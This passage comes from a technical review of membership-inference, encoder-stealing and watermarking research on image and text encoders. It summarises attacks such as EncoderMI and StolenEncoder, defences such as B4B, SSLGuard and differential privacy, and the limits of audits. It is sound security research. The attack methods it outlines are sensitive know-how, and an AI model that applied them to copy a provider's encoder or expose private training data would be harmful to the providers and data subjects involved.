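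None of these differences seems big enough to explain a drop in accuracy from 90 percent to 50. Sun and colleagues also tried two other attacks on the first version of MoCo, and both failed. This suggests that EncoderMI failed because their encoders leaked little, rather than because they ran it wrongly. The original accuracy figures look fragile until someone tests the effect of changing these settings one at a time.

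The table only loosely supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion that better encoders usually leak more. The ResNet-18 got no better between versions 2 and 3, but EncoderMI's accuracy rose by 15 points. The ViT-Small improved by nine points between versions 1 and 2 and leaked no more than before. An encoder's quality is a poor guide to how much it leaks, and the training method seems to matter in its own right.

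The one-vector attack also undermines the premise that a single feature vector reveals little about membership. It matched EncoderMI on the ResNet-18 and beat it by 17 points on the ViT-Small with version 3. Sun and colleagues noticed that members' vectors were shorter on average than non-members' in one of their encoders, and built a test that uses only a vector's length. On ResNet-50 encoders trained with version 3, the test was right 90.7 to 98.2 percent of the time, with one query per image instead of ten. Scaling all vectors to length 1, as OpenAI's and Cohere's text services do, would defeat the default form of this test.

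These accuracies are still weak evidence of whether an inferrer could be confident about any one image. Sun and colleagues also report what share of members each attack catches when it may wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of non-members. They don't state the unit, but it must be percent, because some figures are above 1 and the attacks that do no better than guessing score about 0.1, the percentage of members that guessing would catch. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with version 3, EncoderMI had 96.0 percent accuracy but caught only 3.2 percent of members at that limit. If 1 percent of the tested images were members, about a quarter of the images it flagged at that limit would be members.

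### Later tests on CLIP

Training shadow encoders at CLIP's scale would cost far too much, so later researchers looked for attacks that don't need them. Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, tested whether an image and its caption were a training pair. Their simplest attack classifies a pair as a member if CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption are very similar. A stronger attack starts with pairs known to be non-members, such as those posted after the model's release. It then selects other pairs with unusually high similarity, treats them as members, and trains a classifier on the two groups.

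Against an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, the simple attack identified 7.2 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and the stronger attack identified 72.1 percent. But the members came from LAION and the non-members from three other datasets. Ko and colleagues defend this as realistic, because an attacker would also gather non-members from elsewhere. However, their classifier could have learned to tell the datasets apart, and we couldn't tell from this test if it had.

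Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, avoided the problem by training CLIP models from scratch, so they knew every member. They call audits of public CLIP models "methodologically unreliable" because nobody can be sure which data those models were trained on. In their tests, the stronger attack by Ko and colleagues was only 67 to 69 percent accurate. The task was somewhat different, since it was to determine whether a named person was in the data, but the drop is consistent with the suspicion that the earlier figures were due in large part to differences between datasets.

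Cheng and colleagues' own method starts from a name and repeatedly adjusts random noise to bring its image vector closer to the name's text vector. For a person in the training data, the match tends to be closer and more consistent across runs. With one training photo per person, the method was 91.7 percent accurate on a ResNet-50 but 68.4 percent accurate on ViT-B/32, the architecture in EncoderMI's CLIP test. It also requires the model's gradients, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

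Other recent work targets models that describe images in words. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack*, ask the model for a caption and use a separate encoder to measure how well the caption fits the image. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model, a random member scored higher than a random non-member 82 percent of the time. This attack doesn't use the target's feature vectors, so it provides little evidence about encoder APIs. There still seems to be no published test of EncoderMI on a commercial image encoder whose training images are known.

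### Privacy attacks and data audits

One of the two uses Liu and colleagues give for EncoderMI is a privacy attack. In their example, several hospitals train an encoder together on medical images, and one hospital could find out which images came from the others. The attacker must already have the image, so the harm comes from learning that it was used in training. If every training image came from patients with a certain disease, that would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

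The other use is auditing. Twitter had told the face recognition company Clearview to stop collecting images from its site, and the US Federal Trade Commission had made another company, Ever, delete models it had trained on users' data without permission. EncoderMI would let the owner of a public image check whether a company had trained on it, without needing the company's help.

An attacker can benefit from guesses that are right somewhat more often than chance, but an auditor who accuses a company must be wrong very rarely. The evidence for EncoderMI supports the attacker's use much better than the auditor's. Gong's 2023 talk blurred this difference by labeling a positive result "Member, i.e., unauthorized use" on one slide. The result may be wrong, and even if the image was in the training data, the company may have had permission to use it. The paper is more carefully worded and includes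 the caveat that an audit's result "may not have formal guarantees".

An audit can also test whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person, rather than on a particular image. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) give CLIP several photographs of someone and check which of many names it matches to each one. If it repeatedly picks the right name, they conclude that it was trained on pictures of that person, and they suggest that such tests could prove unauthorized use. This is more persuasive than a similarity score, because a model is unlikely to pick the right name by chance for someone whose pictures it wasn't trained on. The test doesn't show which photographs the company used or where it got them.

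### What would count as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that no ordinary membership test can settle such a dispute. To make a convincing accusation, the owner must show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the company hadn't used the image. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the company's model many times without the image, which an outsider can't do.

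Researchers usually estimate the false-positive rate on other images they know are non-members. Zhang and colleagues object that these images may differ from the disputed one in ways that affect the score, just as news articles published after a model's cutoff date differ from older ones. EncoderMI's joined pictures seem to be an extreme case of the same mistake.

Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because many web articles mention him.

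False accusations can also arise in other ways. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag near neighbours of a member as members too, and a company could use this finding in court to discredit an auditor. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how an author could deliberately cause a false accusation against a language model by planting text online, so that a model trained on the text tests positive for a work that was not in its training data.

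Some replies try to control the errors statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) limits the expected share of positive verdicts that are wrong. That share was about 98 percent in the CLIP example above. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) sets a similar limit when identifying a whole set of training samples. This share is the right quantity to control, but the first method compares each sample with typical non-members, so it still needs non-members that resemble the disputed data.

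Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: random marks called canaries, watermarks, and getting the model to reproduce the data. The third is hard to apply to an encoder, because an encoder returns only vectors. To use a canary, the owner picks one of $N$ possible marks at random and publishes only that one. Later, the owner scores all $N$ marks on the model and ranks them. If the company didn't train on the published mark, its rank is random, so the chance that it lands in the top $k$ is at most $k/N$.

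EncoderMI's average similarity could serve as the score in such a test. A photographer could make 100 versions of a picture, each with a different faint pattern, and publish one at random. If the photographer accused the company only when the published version had the highest similarity of the 100, the chance of a false accusation would be at most 1 percent, regardless of how the company trained its encoder. But the test might often miss real use, because contrastive learning teaches an encoder to ignore small changes.

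Testing many items together can also give stronger evidence. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the training of OLMo 2, an open language model, with some documents swapped in. A coin flip decided which document from each of 7,814 similar pairs went into the training data. They then compared the new model with the original, which was otherwise trained on the same data. Even with this ideal comparison, their main test detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

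The same weak signal was enough to detect the use of a whole collection. With 13 pairs, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would detect real use 80 percent of the time. If the auditor instead compared the model with its published checkpoint from before this stage of training, they would need 87 pairs. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on an image encoder, but a photo agency could prepare for such a test by pairing similar pictures and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. The agency would also need a comparable encoder that hadn't trained on the pictures, or a score such as EncoderMI's that works without one.

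## Defences against copying and membership inference

A provider can't easily make its feature vectors less useful to a thief without also making them less useful to paying customers, because both want accurate vectors for ordinary images.

Services that host classifiers sometimes look for abnormal queries. A traffic sign classifier should receive pictures of traffic signs, so thousands of random photographs would stand out. Yupei Liu and colleagues argue that this is hard to do for an encoder because honest customers send every kind of image, so the provider has no normal query to compare with, and because an attacker can spread the queries across several accounts.

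Limiting the number of queries doesn't look promising either, though Ren and colleagues suggest it. Building and testing four ordinary classifiers with Clarifai's encoder took more than fifty times as many queries as copying it, so a limit low enough to prevent the copying would also have blocked this legitimate use.

### Altering the feature vectors

Yupei Liu and colleagues tested three defences that alter each vector before the API returns it. In the first, the API keeps only the $k$ numbers furthest from zero and sets the others to 0. In the second, it rounds every number to a few decimals. The third, feature poisoning, adds a small change $\delta$ to the vector, chosen to mislead the copy as much as possible:

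$$\max_{\delta}\; d(f_t(x)+\delta,\, f_s(x)) + \lambda\, d(f_t(x)+\delta,\, f_s(\mathcal{A}(x))) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\| \le b$$

This is StolenEncoder's loss, which the attacker tries to minimise and the provider tries to maximise. The bound $b$ limits the size of the change. The provider can't see the attacker's copy $f_s$, so it trains a stand-in on its own data. In the experiments, the provider also knew the attacker's distance measure, augmentations and training settings, which a real provider wouldn't know.

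The table lists target accuracy, then stolen accuracy, on traffic signs for two of the group's encoders. Customers' classifiers also had to work with the altered vectors.

| Defence | STL10 encoder | CIFAR10 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.97% / 74.57% | 80.67% / 79.43% |
| Keeping the 50 largest of 512 numbers | 67.93% / 72.68% | 72.57% / 74.48% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 66.25% / 75.10% | 72.87% / 77.05% |
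| Poisoning, whole vector moves by at most 3 | 73.59% / 73.70% | 82.43% / 71.12% |
| Poisoning, each number moves by at most 0.05 | 60.26% / 56.73% | 70.75% / 56.52% |

Keeping only 50 numbers of each vector and rounding to one decimal both hurt customers more than the thief. On STL10, rounding lowered accuracy by almost nine points for customers but did not lower it for the thief. This is probably because the copy learns from thousands of rounded vectors, so the errors partly cancel out, and the copy then produces unrounded vectors. A customer's classifier always receives rounded ones.

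In Yupei Liu and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, poisoning with a bound of 3 on the whole vector lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by eight points, while the target's accuracy rose slightly. This contradicts their conclusion that poisoning hurts the copy only by hurting the target. The copy's 71.12 percent was also no better than the 71.40 percent they got by training an encoder locally on the same number of images, so the attacker gained nothing from the queries. On STL10, the same bound barely affected either encoder, and a bound of 5 reduced the target's accuracy more than the copy's.

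Poisoning therefore looks more promising than the paper suggests, but the good result comes from one encoder and one task. It also relied on knowing the attacker's settings, which a thief could change.

Ren and colleagues later found that an attacker can often tell which alteration a provider uses and undo much of it. On CIFAR-10, their method, BESA, raised the accuracy of a StolenEncoder copy from 63.55 to 76.12 percent when the provider kept only the largest numbers, and from 64.57 to 77.23 percent when the provider rounded the numbers. The largest gain was 24.63 points, for a simpler attack on a digit encoder whose provider combined rounding with noise. BESA still raised StolenEncoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 12 points when the attacker had prepared only for defences the provider wasn't using.

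However, the "noise poisoning" in these tests used random noise rather than the targeted changes that worked on CIFAR10. Ren and colleagues also overstate how well alteration works against attacks without BESA. In the test they cite, poisoning cut the stolen encoder's accuracy from 78.12 to 42.07 percent, but it also cut the target encoder's from 79.69 to 49.49 percent, which few customers would accept.

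### Tracking how much of the feature space an account has seen

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that treats accounts differently depending on how varied their queries are. A customer sorting pictures of clothing gets vectors from a small region of the feature space, while a thief trying to copy the whole encoder needs vectors from all over it.

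The API first estimates each account's coverage by sorting the vectors it returns into 4,096 buckets and recording the share $c$ of buckets the account has filled. A hash function assigns the buckets and usually puts similar vectors in the same one. In the researchers' tests, 50,000 queries for a single task filled less than 30 percent of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet pictures filled 80 percent.

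The API then adds random noise that grows with coverage. With the researchers' settings, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma(c) = 10^{-6}\left(10^{6c/0.8} - 1\right)$$

This is about 0.0002 at 30 percent coverage, 0.006 at 50 percent and 1 at 80 percent, so a customer with one task would hardly notice the noise.

To stop a thief from spreading queries over several accounts, the API also transforms each account's vectors in a different secret way, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers. This doesn't affect customers, because their classifiers learn from the transformed vectors. A thief with two accounts has to send the same images through both to learn how to convert one set of vectors into the other, which uses up queries and gives an imperfect conversion.

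Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B on an encoder trained on ImageNet. These are the accuracies on CIFAR10:

| User | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Thief, one account, 50,000 queries | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Thief, one account, 100,000 queries | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Thief, two accounts, 50,000 queries each | not given | 39.6% |
| Thief, six accounts, about 16,700 queries each | not given | 26.6% |

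With one account, sending more queries made the copy worse. Giving everyone the same amount of noise worked much less well, because it either bothered nobody or hurt customers and thieves alike. (The noise figures don't quite fit together. Dubiński and colleagues say a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces customers' classifiers to guessing, but they also report that a fixed 10 costs only about 15 to 40 points.)

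The tests of B4B start at 50,000 queries, ten times as many as the theft from Clarifai needed. A thief who sends only 5,000 images probably fills far fewer buckets and gets nearly clean vectors. B4B could also add noise to the vectors of honest customers with varied images, such as a company that makes a general photo library searchable.

In *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (2026), Xiao, Dong and colleagues then reported an attack that bypasses all three parts of B4B and produces a copy that performs almost as well as the original encoder.

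### Watermarks

A provider that can't prevent copying can still try to prove it afterwards. One way is to build a watermark, a secret behaviour, into the encoder and later look for it in a suspected copy. The provider has to find the copy first, which may never happen if the thief only uses it privately.

Cong, He and Zhang (2022) developed *SSLGuard*, a watermark for image encoders. The owner keeps secret 100 images overlaid with a special pattern, a random vector of 256 numbers, and a small decoder network. The owner adjusts the encoder and trains the decoder so that the decoder turns the encoder's output for the patterned images into a vector close to the secret one.

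To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it the patterned images, decodes the answers and checks whether more than half have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the secret vector. If so, the owner concludes that the encoder is a copy. Chance matches are very unlikely if an unrelated encoder's decoded answers are effectively random, because the similarity of two random vectors of this length has a standard deviation of about 0.06, which puts 0.5 about eight standard deviations from the average.

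A thief doesn't send patterned images, so a copy might never learn the secret behaviour. Cong and colleagues therefore simulate a theft while embedding the watermark, training their own copy and adjusting the pattern and the decoder until the secret vector can be read from that copy too. In nine later thefts, the decoder's output matched the secret vector for 90 to 100 percent of the patterned images, compared with none without the simulation. The watermark changed the encoder's accuracy on other tasks by less than two points.

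But all nine thefts resembled the simulated one in using STL10 images and measuring closeness by cosine similarity. Cong and colleagues didn't test whether the watermark survives a theft that uses very different images or StolenEncoder's loss. *T2S* (2026) still uses the approach of simulating the theft, and applies it to models in general.

A thief can also try to remove the watermark from the finished copy. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports a removal method that cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79 percent, though this was for models in general, not encoders. Rotating the copy's feature vectors would probably defeat SSLGuard's decoder, which relies on the original arrangement of the numbers. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes an ownership test for embedding services that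 withstands such changes.

Much of the recent work protects text encoders. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, describe how three kinds of watermark fail:

- Some methods alter the vectors of texts that contain secret trigger words. A thief can defeat these by paraphrasing the texts.
- Others apply a secret transformation to every vector, which a thief can disrupt by shifting or cutting off some of the numbers.
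- Methods such as *RegionMarker* (2025) alter vectors that fall in certain regions of the feature space. These resist paraphrasing, but an innocent encoder may happen to show the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues' own method, GeoMark, also uses regions but is designed to avoid false alarms. The provider picks the vector of one ordinary text as a secret target, along with several regions far from it. When a customer's text falls in one of these regions, the API moves its vector slightly towards the target. A copy trained on these vectors learns to do the same. To test a suspected copy, the provider checks whether it places texts from the regions closer to the target text than other texts. An encoder that isn't a copy should place them further away, because the provider chose distant regions.

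The provider compares the suspect encoder's vectors only with each other, so shuffling them all in the same way makes no difference. In the researchers' tests, the watermark survived paraphrasing and changes to the vectors' dimensions. But they count a p-value below 0.05 as proof, which could flag up to one in 20 innocent services. An accusation of theft should require a much stricter threshold.

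### Proving theft from the training data

*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) uses the owner's private training images as evidence of copying, so the owner doesn't have to alter the encoder. The method relies on a copy inheriting some of the original's overfitting, which is too slight to detect from one image but may be detectable across thousands.

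An arbitrator, who needs access to the private training images and the suspect encoder, splits the images into two parts and fits a statistical model to the encoder's vectors for the first part. They then check whether this model assigns a higher likelihood to the vectors of the second part than to those of new images of the same kind. If it does, with a p-value below 0.05, they conclude that the encoder is stolen.

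The p-values ranged from 0.0000009 to 0.04 for copies of a CIFAR10 encoder, and were 0.30 and 0.37 for two independent encoders. The test still worked after the researchers shuffled the copies' outputs. But in the ImageNet tests, one independent encoder had a p-value of 0.075, close to the cutoff.

The test also often misses thefts that use few images. When the thief copied an ImageNet encoder with 50,000 STL10 images, the p-value was 0.063, which is inconclusive. With 100,000 images, it was 0.0001. StolenEncoder needed 64,058 such images to copy Google's ImageNet encoder, but only a few thousand for smaller targets.

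A false accusation seems most likely when the training data isn't private. The test can't distinguish a copied encoder from one that a rival trained on the same images, so a rival that collected the same public photographs from the internet could be falsely accused. The innocent encoders in the experiments were all trained on different datasets, so the results don't cover this case.

### Protecting the training images

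Dataset inference is a form of membership inference over many images, so a provider that makes its training images harder to detect may also make its encoder harder to identify. Similarly, Hongbin Liu and colleagues point out that a countermeasure against EncoderMI can protect hospital images from an attacker but can also let a provider evade an audit.

Gong and his colleagues tested early stopping as a countermeasure to EncoderMI, their membership inference method. Early stopping ends training before the encoder overfits much. In their CIFAR10 experiment, it reduced the accuracy of both EncoderMI and the downstream classifier. They found a similar trade-off when the target encoder was trained with fewer of the augmentations that the inferrer used. A larger training set may be a better remedy if the provider can get one, since it also weakens EncoderMI and usually improves the encoder.

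None of this guarantees anything about a particular image. Differential privacy does. It requires a training method $T$ whose result depends very little on any one image. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one image, and any set $S$ of possible encoders,

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no test can multiply the odds that an image is a member by more than $e$, about 2.7. If half the tested images are members, no attack can be more than 73 percent accurate. If only 1 percent are, a positive result can raise the probability for an image to at most 2.7 percent. (Practical methods usually also allow a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.)

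The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit each example's influence and add random noise to every update. This is harder with contrastive learning because SimCLR's loss for one image also depends on all the others in the batch. Hongbin Liu and colleagues left adapting the method to contrastive learning for future work. They warned that the noise might make downstream classifiers much less accurate, but did not measure the effect.

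The EncoderMI paper also suggests two adversarial countermeasures but doesn't test them. The provider could simulate EncoderMI during training and penalise the encoder whenever the attack succeeds. Or the API could add small changes to its vectors that fool the inference classifier, as Jia, Gong and others had done for confidence scores with a 2019 defence called MemGuard. This is harder for an encoder because EncoderMI compares ten vectors with each other, so the right change to one depends on the other nine.

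Differential privacy might ease the conflict between patients and auditors, because its guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$ images. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a patient with one scan in the training data would have strong protection, while a photo agency with thousands of pictures in it might still detect that its collection was used. But a patient with ten scans would have a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows an attacker's odds that the scans were used to rise by a factor of about 22,000. A hospital would therefore need to apply the guarantee to each patient instead of each image, which requires more noise.
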